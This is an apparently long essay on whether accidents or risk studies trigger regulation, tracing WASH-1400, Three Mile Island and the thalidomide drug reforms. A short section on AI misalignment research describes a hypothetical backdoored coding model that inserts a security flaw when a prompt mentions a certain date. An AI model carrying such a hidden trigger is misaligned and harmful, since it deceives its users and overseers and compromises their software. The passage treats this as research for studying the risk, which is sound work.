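# Accidents and risk studies as triggers of regulation: nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and AI misalignment research

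## What counts as a trigger of regulation, and what is being compared?

Governments base safety rules for dangerous technologies on risk studies, in which experts predict a harm before it happens, and on accidents, in which the harm or something close to it occurs. Scholars of regulation tend to credit the accidents. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a history of the US drug law of 1938, describes it as a commonplace in the field that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. American nuclear power and American pharmaceuticals each offer a case in which a shocking event followed years of prediction or argument. Both histories are relevant to research into dangerous behaviour in AI systems, where the evidence comes largely from laboratory tests that have injured nobody.

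On 30 October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced the final report of its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, on 28 March, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The NRC responded with an Action Plan of 176 items, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission should report on progress in implementing lessons learned*, a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

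In the drug case, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry in 1959, but his reform bill made little progress. On 15 July 1962 *The Washington Post* ran a story by Morton Mintz, which he recalls in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*. The story was about a government medical officer who had kept thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market. Congress passed a strengthened bill on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story.

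Nuclear power and pharmaceuticals are a small sample, and they attract attention because their outcomes are famous. Histories tend to leave out accidents that led to no rule and studies whose advice an agency adopted without publicity. These two cases can therefore show how an event leads to a rule, but not how often that happens.

The two cases are also less parallel than the dates suggest. WASH-1400 forecast reactor accidents, and one followed. The disaster in the drug case was a wave of birth defects, which nobody at Kefauver's hearings had forecast. The witnesses' arguments for reform were about drug prices, extravagant advertising and what *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) reports as the "sorry state" of the science behind claims that drugs worked.

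### Studies, accidents and near misses

A *prospective risk study* is an analysis or experiment that describes a possible harm before it has occurred. WASH-1400, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), fits this definition. According to its executive summary, the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", because the roughly fifty commercial plants then running had never had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The study used *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which lists the ways a system can fail, estimates how often each occurs, and combines this with the consequences. In January 1979 the NRC backed away from the study's numbers more than from its method, and in the same statement it supported wider use of PRA in regulatory decisions.

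An *accident* is a real failure that does serious harm, while a *near miss* is a real malfunction that could have done so but did not. Famous cases can be hard to classify. Three Mile Island was an accident for the plant's owner but arguably a near miss for the people living nearby. It involved *core damage*, overheating that breaks or melts the nuclear fuel, and it destroyed a very expensive reactor. But the crisis ended without a major release of dangerous radiation, according to the NRC's *Our History*, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped technology policy, lists the harm as "too small to measure".

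Thalidomide is a difficult case for a different reason. Thousands of children in Europe were born with malformed limbs, but American regulators never approved the drug, and *Part III* of the Food and Drug Administration's own history calls the disaster "narrowly averted". That phrase slightly understates the harm, because the manufacturer had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 affected births in the United States. Still, neither of these two well-known American triggers involved a large number of American victims, which counts against the claim that legislatures act only after many deaths.

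A *focusing event* is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and applied it loosely to crises, symbols that catch on, and even a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets it out, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. That harm must fall on an identifiable place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

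Because this definition includes future harm, an event can qualify without any victims. The definition also requires the event to be sudden, which is much harder for a risk study to satisfy. WASH-1400, for example, circulated as a draft in April 1974, eighteen months before the final version, so anyone professionally interested had time to form an opinion. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 falls outside the classic definition, since it built up over time and experts had expected something like it. By the same reasoning, the focusing event in the thalidomide case was the burst of American publicity in the summer of 1962 rather than the births, which had accumulated slowly on another continent.

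Birkland writes only of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. This wording helps avoid a circular argument, in which a historian calls something a focusing event because a law followed it and then uses the focusing event to explain the law.

A *policy window*, also Kingdon's idea, is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe three "streams" that mostly run independently: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and the politics of the moment. An advocate can join them during a window. An accident supplies the problem, but it cannot by itself supply a workable bill or a majority.

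### Attention, statutes, rules and practice

"The accident changed policy" can mean at least four things. Often some of them are true and others are not, so a claim about influence is incomplete unless it is clear which one is meant.

The weakest effect is attention, which DeLeo and colleagues measure by counting mentions in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times*. An event can easily draw attention without changing policy. School shootings in the United States reliably reach the agenda but seldom change the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats reaching the agenda and adopting a policy as separate outcomes, and describes later versions of Kingdon's theory that give each its own window of opportunity.

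A new statute is the effect that historians notice most, because it has a date and a name. An agency can also write new rules under powers it already holds, without a vote in the legislature, and these rules can come before or after a statute. After seven people in Chicago died from Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, the FDA issued requirements for tamper-resistant packaging in 1982, as Meadows recounts. Congress passed its Anti-Tampering Act the following year. Anyone who looked only for statutes would date the response a year late and miss the packaging requirements.

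Another kind of change is in practice, meaning what companies, hospitals or plant operators actually do. Practice can change without a new law. After it emerged in 1964 that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent, more research hospitals set up committees to review such experiments, a decade before Congress passed the National Research Act. A law can also pass and leave practice as it was. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

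### Three tests for a trigger

A *trigger* is an event or finding without which lawmakers or regulators would not have adopted a given rule when they did, or in the form they did. The definition includes findings because limiting it to accidents would rule out risk studies without looking at the evidence. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* counts journalism and research among the events that scholars credit with new laws, including Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which made it easier to pass the 1906 food and drug law.

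The trouble is that the definition is counterfactual, and nobody can rerun 1962 without thalidomide. Three tests give indirect evidence.

**Timing.** An event is more likely to be a trigger if the rule came soon after it and regulation moved faster than before. In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) looks for effects in the two years after an event, but allows that some take much longer. The comparison with the earlier pace matters more, because a rule that was already coming can also appear soon after an event. AI Impacts notes that safety regulation of nuclear power was already increasing before Three Mile Island, and that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants.

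A rule matches its trigger in **content** if it addresses what went wrong. The American drug law of 1938 is a very close match. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent that it had not tested, and more than 100 people died. The new law made manufacturers show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Mad cow disease is a poor match for Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops. AI Impacts lists it among the events behind that resistance but rates its relevance to the crops as low. A poor match does not rule out an event as a cause, because frightened people generalise from one danger to others, but it does suggest that somebody used the event to advance a concern that had another source.

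An event may explain both the date and the text of a rule, but if someone had drafted the rule beforehand, the event can hardly explain the whole text. Birkland argues that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new policies by themselves. A stalled bill is ambiguous evidence that an event triggered regulation. Lawmakers had something ready to pass, which makes the event a plausible trigger, but they might have passed it in a few years anyway.

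An invented case shows how the tests work together. In 2010 an engineer warns that a country's cable cars depend on a single brake. A bill to require a second brake sits in committee for four years. In March 2014 a brake fails, a cabin slides into a station and six people break bones. In June parliament passes a law that requires a second brake, bans alcohol in the cabins and doubles the number of inspectors. The transport ministry had already announced the increase in inspectors in autumn 2013.

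The second brake requirement passes both the timing test and the content test. It had been proposed before the accident, so the accident probably explains why it became law in 2014, and the engineer's warning explains what it requires. Both count as triggers under the definition. The alcohol ban passes the timing test but fails the content test, because a member of parliament used the opportunity to introduce it. The extra inspectors fail the timing test, because the ministry had decided on them before the accident. Since these three provisions of the same law get different results, the tests have to be applied to each provision rather than to the law as a whole.

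### Who regulated reactors and drugs

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power in the United States and regulating its safety. Critics in the 1960s charged that its rules were too weak on reactor safety, radiation and the siting of plants. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation on 19 January 1975. WASH-1400, which began under the AEC in 1972, was therefore finished under an agency with no duty to promote reactors. The reorganisation was a large statutory change, and it came more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident.

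Before thalidomide, drug regulation rested on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The bill had stalled in Congress from 1933 until the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, which, according to FDA's *Part II*, reshaped its drug provisions and led to its passage. The act required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug, but they could begin selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days. The act also had no *efficacy requirement*, so manufacturers did not have to show that a drug worked before selling it.

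### Misalignment and model organisms

*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. A *model organism of misalignment* is an AI model that researchers train to show a misaligned behaviour so that they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. For example, a team might train a coding model to write sound programs but insert a security flaw whenever the request mentions a certain date. The team then puts the model through ordinary safety training and tests whether it still inserts the flaw, but the flawed code never runs on anyone's computer.

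An experiment like this is a prospective risk study. WASH-1400 estimated the probability of reactor accidents that nobody had seen, whereas the model organism demonstrates the behaviour but gives no estimate of how often it would arise in a model that nobody had trained to misbehave. A near miss would be a case in which a model in commercial use inserted such a flaw into a customer's software without having been trained to, and a reviewer caught it in time. The experiment doesn't qualify because its malfunction is staged.

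People who work on AI risk disagree about what counts as a *warning shot*. One definition that AI Impacts quotes requires a global catastrophe, which would exclude nearly everything policymakers are likely to face in time to act on it. The more useful definition is an AI incident that is serious enough to alert people to larger risks but is not itself catastrophic. Neither definition includes staged tests.

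## What did the 1975 Reactor Safety Study find, and why did it change so little?

The Reactor Safety Study was the third attempt by American nuclear officials to describe a very bad reactor accident. The first came in 1957, when Congress was preparing a law to compensate the public after an accident and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how much compensation might be needed. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the report, known as WASH-740. It described a scenario in which the water that cools the nuclear fuel escapes, called a *loss-of-coolant accident*, and the emergency cooling system and containment building also fail. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the result as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

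WASH-740 gave no well-founded estimate of how likely such an accident was. The AEC polled experts and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that one could be worked out. In fairness to Brookhaven, Congress had wanted an upper limit, and no commercial plant was yet running. But opponents of nuclear power now had an official death toll without a credible probability, and AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray later called the report an "albatross around our necks".

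In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lead to a less severe estimate. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that the estimate might be worse because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. He was right, and the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

The AEC then looked for probabilities to go with its estimates of deaths. From the limited operating record, a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The lowest figure implies that a single reactor would run for about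 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish any of the update.

Soon afterwards, the missing probabilities became much more important. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants realised that a molten core might break through the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that engineers had until then relied on containment to hold in the radioactivity in any accident. Afterwards they had to argue that a disaster was possible but extremely improbable, and nobody could calculate how improbable.

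Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, who had already criticised the AEC for testing nuclear weapons in the Aleutian Islands, asked in 1970 to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused, but promised him a new study. It set aside about $200,000 and a few staff, who made no progress. A federal court then ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards, the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted a justification for leaving the worst accidents out of environmental reviews, and the Joint Committee wanted a report it could hold hearings on. In March 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met him to plan the work, was still asking himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

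### How the study calculated risk

Rasmussen's team examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one for each of the two main types of American reactor. No commercial reactor of these types had melted its fuel, so the team had no data on whole accidents. They estimated the probability of such an accident by combining the probabilities of smaller, fairly common failures in pumps, valves, pipes and switches, for which data existed.

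An accident sequence starts with an *initiating event*, such as a broken pipe or the loss of electricity from the grid. Automatic shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel go on producing heat for a long time, so the reactor is safe only if something keeps removing that heat.

An *event tree* follows the initiating event forward in time and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives a simple example that begins with a broken pipe. The reactor should shut itself down, either of two emergency pumps should replace the lost water, and other equipment should then remove the heat. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with either a cooled reactor or core damage.

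The team estimated the probability of each branch with a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A pump may deliver no water because its switch is faulty, because it has no power, or because a valve in its pipe has stuck. The analyst adds the probabilities if any one cause is enough (a good approximation when they are small) and multiplies them if several things must fail together. Rasmussen's team had planned to use only fault trees, but found that they handled dependencies between safety systems badly, and added event trees for that part.

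Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures is valid only when the failures are independent. A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables several components at once, such as a maintenance crew making the same mistake on both pumps. The team regarded its treatment of these failures as the most uncertain part of its work, because a reactor has far too many possible interactions to check one by one.

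A small pipe break shows how much it matters. Suppose that either of two pumps can replace the lost water, and that each fails to start one time in 100. In the table below, the frequency of the break comes from WASH-1400, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. The study put the chance of a loss-of-coolant accident at about one in 1,000 per reactor-year, according to NRC staff in a survey enclosed with Lewis (1979), a letter by the agency's lawyer Stephen Lewis.

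| How cooling fails after the break | Chance, given a break | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| One maintenance error disables both pumps | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Operators switch the pumps off by mistake | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All three together | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 90,000 |

An engineer who considered only the first row would judge this plant more than a hundred times safer than it is. The second pump does not protect against the mistake that accounts for most of the total. Small breaks can also add more to the total than large ones. If large breaks are ten times rarer and the same mistakes can follow them, they contribute a tenth as much.

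The remaining steps estimate the harm a melted core would cause. Most likely, the molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor, and the soil beneath would trap most of the radioactivity. Less often, pressure would burst the containment building and send radioactive material into the air. If that happened in one core melt out of 100, and the wind blew towards a town one day in ten, radioactive material in the example would reach the town about once in 90 million reactor-years. The real study used a computer to work through 140,000 cases that combined radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

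### What it found

The NRC's final report put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that it expected to be running by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. The published draft had said one in 17,000. (The study's foreword dates that draft to August 1974, four months later than the NRC's own 1979 statement does.)

The result surprised the people who had commissioned the study. The figure in general use was one in a million, and Rasmussen had given the commissioners that number in May 1973 for a core melt with serious health effects, before his team had done much of its fault-tree work. The final estimate for core melts of every kind was fifty times as high.

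But the study estimated milder consequences than earlier work had. Outside the plant, most core melts would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage. An accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards had a probability of about one in 3 million per reactor-year, so by the study's figures only one core melt in 150 would be that bad. The largest accident it reported, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion.

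The most useful result for a regulator was the list of what caused core melts. AEC rules required each plant to withstand certain "design-basis accidents", the most severe of which was the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. The study found that large breaks contributed less than people had assumed. Small breaks, human error, common-cause failures and *transients* (disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that force a reactor to shut down) contributed more. General Electric, which sold reactors and wanted the AEC to ease its containment requirements, had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list of design-basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. WASH-1400, the regulator's own study, put numbers to that argument.

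Few readers got that far, because the executive summary focused on comparing nuclear accidents with fires, plane crashes, dam failures, hurricanes and meteorites. It estimated that a person living near a plant had a one in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. With 100 reactors running, a nuclear accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many. The charts gave the nuclear probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

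These comparisons counted only people who died soon after the accident. A later table in the same summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million exposed people, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in all. According to the summary, these would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers such a population would normally have each year, and there were no figures on delayed deaths for the other hazards. Both points are reasonable, but the cancers would still occur, and a reader who looked only at the charts would not have known about them.

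### From the press release to the Lewis report

When the NRC released the final report in October 1975, its press release called it "a soundly based and impressive work" and repeated the most striking comparisons. Hanauer, who worked at the agency and had helped to launch the study, was less confident. He wrote in a May 1975 memo, quoted by Lochbaum, that "you can make probabilistic numbers prove anything", by which he meant that they prove nothing.

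Outside critics had already sent about 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, and many felt that the study team had dismissed their concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), a book from a group critical of nuclear safety regulation, disputed the use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. On 14 March 1977 Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House interior committee, held a hearing on the report. He then told the NRC's chairman that many people believed it gave a "misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness of its conclusions". Udall wanted an independent group to write a new summary, but the NRC offered a technical review of the whole study, which turned out to be much more damaging.

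The review group's seven members included earlier critics and defenders of the study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, began by calling the method sound and saying that the NRC should use it more. They also described WASH-1400 as the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. One member, Frank von Hippel, added in a footnote that he doubted the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

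The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had "greatly understated" their margin of error. The data were thin, the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The group did not believe WASH-1400's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. It also found errors that overstated the risk, such as giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The report was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it, and its executive summary described it poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

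Harold Lewis repeated the central point on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said that Rasmussen's group had claimed to know far too much about the risk, though it had not overstated or understated the risk itself. The invented example above shows how much a single uncertain number can matter. If the chance that operators switch off the pumps could be anything from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the total ranges from about one core melt in 480,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000.

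Operating experience was also too limited to check the study's estimate of the core-melt rate. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been one per 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times the study's estimate, the chance of no melt in that time would have been roughly three in four.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the group's findings. In its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report (WASH-1400)* (1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the summary, disowned the overall risk figure, conceded that the peer review had been inadequate, and promised to check its past letters and statements for claims that needed correcting. It still backed the method, but newspapers simplified the story. Bartel reproduces the headlines of 20 January, in which *The Washington Post* reported that the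 NRC called the study "unreliable" and *The New York Times* that the agency had revoked its support. Staff seem to have understood the statement the same way. The NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Tom Murley, who later ran the agency's office of reactor regulation, recalling a "chilling effect on the staff". It also describes how PRA recovered after Three Mile Island.

### What the staff did with it

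NRC staff did use the study in the three years after its publication. In October 1978, after receiving the Lewis report, the NRC's executive director asked each office to list the ways it had used WASH-1400. The resulting survey, which Stephen Lewis later enclosed with his letter, is the best evidence of the study's effect inside the agency.

Staff reported only two cases in which they had relied directly on the study's absolute risk figures. In more than sixty others, they had used its numbers to illustrate or confirm conclusions they had reached on other grounds. Harold Denton, who ran the office of reactor regulation and compiled the results, thought this showed "a cautious and prudent application". He also admitted that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainties.

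The individual entries are more revealing than the totals because many of the decisions favoured reactor operators. Staff cited the study's estimates of pipe failure to support letting three reactors with failing steam generator tubes run for another 60 days. At San Onofre in California, the study's data helped justify a six-month exemption from the rule that emergency cooling must survive the failure of any single component. In another case, staff considered the possibility that a plant would lose outside power within an hour of a loss-of-coolant accident. They multiplied one in 1,000 by one in 50,000, got one in 50 million, and concluded that no operating licence needed to change, although inspectors were to check the backup generators and emergency procedures.

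The study could even support a looser standard. In a report on reactors that fail to shut down when they should, staff used the study's core-melt estimate as a benchmark and recommended a safety objective of one in a million per reactor-year. According to Wellock, the staff's earlier informal goal for any single type of accident had been one in ten million.

The inspection office was one exception. It compared its procedures with the study's list of high-risk events to check that the relevant equipment was getting attention, and it was looking for ways to direct inspections by risk, with an emphasis on human factors. But most of the licensing questions in the survey were about whether a plant could keep running or whether a rule could stay as it was, and the study's low probability estimates made it easy to answer yes. One critic, D. L. Basdekas, argued in a memo of November 1978 that reliance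 on WASH-1400 had contributed to faulty regulatory decisions. Denton replied that nobody could determine from the record how far the study had influenced staff views, which is probably true.

### Why it changed so little

One explanation is that the leaders of the AEC, which sponsored the study, wanted reassurance. Wellock documents this in detail. The agency's general manager hoped that the study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey, a passionate supporter of nuclear power, at first resisted any study of consequences, and said, "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it." Ramey later added the comparison with everyday risks that grew into the executive summary.

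This explains the summary and the publicity well, but what happened next less well. The final report came out under the NRC, which had no duty to promote reactors. Saul Levine, the study's staff director, had wanted it to be a working tool for regulators all along. When it came out, he used it to look for rules that were too strict or too weak, and he found both.

The low headline figure probably mattered more. The study found that core melts were more frequent than officials had believed but that their consequences were milder. Multiplying frequency by consequences gave a small risk, which the summary presented. Lewis and colleagues noted that the summary was by far the most widely read part of the report among policymakers. Anyone who read only the summary would have seen no reason to rearrange the NRC's work. The survey suggests that even staff who read further often drew the same conclusion.

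The study's understated uncertainty destroyed its reputation, but the dates make it a poor explanation for the lack of action. The NRC publicly stood behind the report from October 1975 until January 1979, and it did little about small breaks even then. Three Mile Island came only ten weeks after the NRC withdrew its support, which is hardly long enough for a chilling effect to have stopped much. The false confidence may have done its damage less directly, by drawing the argument toward the study's calculations. Opponents of nuclear power put much of their effort into attacking those calculations, even though the finding that core melts were fifty times as likely as officials had assumed could have helped their case. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, recalled in a lecture quoted by Bartel that opponents thought the study "couldn't possibly be right" because they expected any core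 melt to contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

The agency's organisation was another obstacle. By 1976 Levine, who was interested in risk assessment, worked in the NRC's research office, while other offices handled licensing and regulation. Lewis and colleagues recommended closer coordination between the two sides, which implies that there had been too little. From 1967 the AEC had also steered its safety research towards whether emergency cooling would work, an issue that dominated bitter hearings in 1972. Given that history, the NRC was likely to keep working on large pipe breaks unless someone made it stop.

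Finally, nobody could compare the calculation with a real accident in which a small leak and a confused operator had melted the fuel. PRA recovered quickly after Three Mile Island, which supports this explanation, but it is also the hardest to test because it rests on a single study and a single accident. The safest conclusion may be that the low headline figure and the agency's habits were enough to produce inaction, and that an accident was one of the few things that could have overcome them.

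### Was there anything to act on?

WASH-1400 concluded that the risk from reactors was low, which raises a serious objection to using it to test whether governments ignore predictions of harm. A finding of low risk isn't a call for stricter rules, so regulators who left the rules alone were acting in line with the study. On this view, Three Mile Island did not succeed where the study had failed, because the study was never an attempt to bring about stricter rules.

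Much of this is right. Rasmussen's team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, and said that a wider part of society should decide. It would be unfair to describe WASH-1400 as an ignored warning that reactors in general were too dangerous.

WASH-1400's estimate of the total risk was separate from its ranking of the causes. The NRC could accept that the total risk was low and still have reason to shift its attention to the causes near the top of the ranking, which included small breaks, transients and human error.

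In September 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues reported that the study's findings on these three contributors were "not adequately reflected in the priorities" of either the NRC's research or regulatory groups, so their criticism did not rely on hindsight. The study had also identified the loss of all AC power at a plant as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on that until 1988. This evidence is limited because Lewis and colleagues criticized priorities without naming a particular rule that the NRC should have written. The case therefore has no equivalent of a drafted bill waiting in a committee.

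One weakness did get a prompt response. The largest single contributor to core melts that the team found for pressurised-water reactors, the type at Surry, was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Lewis and colleagues mention that the reactors with this problem had dealt with it by 1978. The change matched the finding exactly and happened without an accident or much publicity, so the study was probably its trigger by the definition used here.

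The valve problem affected a specific part in a specific group of reactors, and engineers could fix it without changing anyone's general view of nuclear safety. Small breaks and operator error involved the design, control room and training at every plant, so no single repair would have dealt with them.

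## What did regulators change after Three Mile Island?

Three Mile Island Unit 2 stood on an island in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Pumps pushed water through its core under such high pressure that the water did not boil. The hot water then passed through steam generators, where it heated a separate loop of water. This second loop made steam for the turbine and carried heat away from the reactor. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the second loop stopped. (A timeline in Bartel dates the accident to 24 March, which is a mistake.)

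Losing this water supply is a fairly ordinary fault, and the plant handled it at first. The turbine shut down, a relief valve opened to relieve the rising pressure in the reactor's own loop, and within seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. Backup pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because maintenance workers had left valves closed. Operators found the valves after eight minutes and opened them.

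The relief valve did much more damage. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, as a similar valve had at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. This was a small loss-of-coolant accident, but the operators did not know it. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve received an electrical signal to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed.

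Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds some steam above the water and keeps the loop at the right pressure. Water rose through this tank towards the open valve at its top, and steam forming in the reactor pushed more water after it, so the gauge read high while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps.

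Soon after five o'clock the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the operators started shutting them down to prevent damage. The water level fell below the top of the core, which overheated and melted. At about 6:20 someone closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck, but the operators did not restore stable cooling until that evening. About half of the core melted, but engineers learned this only years later, when they could look inside. The melted fuel stayed in the steel reactor vessel.

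### Doses and health

Some radioactive gas escaped. The NRC estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average of about one millirem each, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone standing at the plant boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem, about as much as a year of natural background radiation.

These two million people received a combined dose of about 2,000 person-rem (two million times a thousandth of a rem). Radiation agencies usually assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with about five deaths for every 10,000 person-rem. On that assumption, the accident would eventually cause about one cancer death in a population where several hundred thousand people will die of cancer anyway. No survey could detect one extra death, so "no identifiable deaths" is more accurate than "no deaths".

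Several of the dose studies reviewed in *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the accident had a negligible effect on physical health but had demoralised people. A minority of researchers and many residents have disputed the dose estimates. The distress is understandable, since residents were "whipsawed by conflicting information" from the authorities and by sometimes exaggerated press reports, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the NRC's own historian. On the third day the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area.

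Three Mile Island is the closest historical match to an AI incident without victims. The match is imperfect because the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

### Two inquiries

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979 with 44 numbered recommendations. The NRC also set up a Special Inquiry Group under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, which reported in January 1980. GAO judged the investigations generally consistent, though they varied in depth, and added that its own earlier reports had identified many of the same problems.

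The Kemeny Commission thought the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It blamed not only the operators' mistakes that morning but also their training, the confusing control room, the utility's management and the attitudes of the NRC. Its recommendations covered all of these, along with emergency planning, research on radiation and the public's right to information.

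The commission's first recommendation was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator within the executive branch. Carter's 1980 reorganisation plan instead kept the commissioners in charge of policy but greatly expanded the chairman's authority over management. GAO supported the plan. It took effect without a new statute because, under the law at the time, a president's reorganisation plan did so unless Congress voted against it.

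### The Action Plan

In May 1980 the NRC published its Action Plan, which combined the inquiries' recommendations with those of NRC staff. Its 176 items ranged from plant design and operation to emergency planning and the NRC's organisation. A companion volume responds to comments that the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry trade association, made on an earlier draft, and describes where the NRC changed the plan as a result.

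Many of the new requirements directly addressed what had gone wrong. Plants had to install an indicator of the relief valve's actual position and instruments that could warn of inadequate core cooling. They also had to put an engineer on every shift to advise the operators when something unusual happened.

The NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*, a review published ten years after the accident, reports that every utility had extensively revised its training programmes. The NRC's licensing examinations now concentrated on plant operations, and the agency had raised the pass mark. It also required utilities to have a simulator on which operators could practise diagnosing and recovering from malfunctions. A new control-room display brought together the most important safety readings.

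Confusion over evacuation during the accident showed that emergency planning had been weak. In August 1980, the NRC issued rules requiring plans for a zone of about ten miles around each plant, where people might have to shelter or leave, and a second zone of about fifty miles, where officials might have to control food and water. Local authorities and utilities had to hold regular exercises together.

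A task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had already proposed these distances in December 1978, partly on the basis of WASH-1400's estimates of how far dangerous doses would spread. The proposal became a binding rule in 1980 because of the accident, but the rule's requirements came partly from the earlier risk study.

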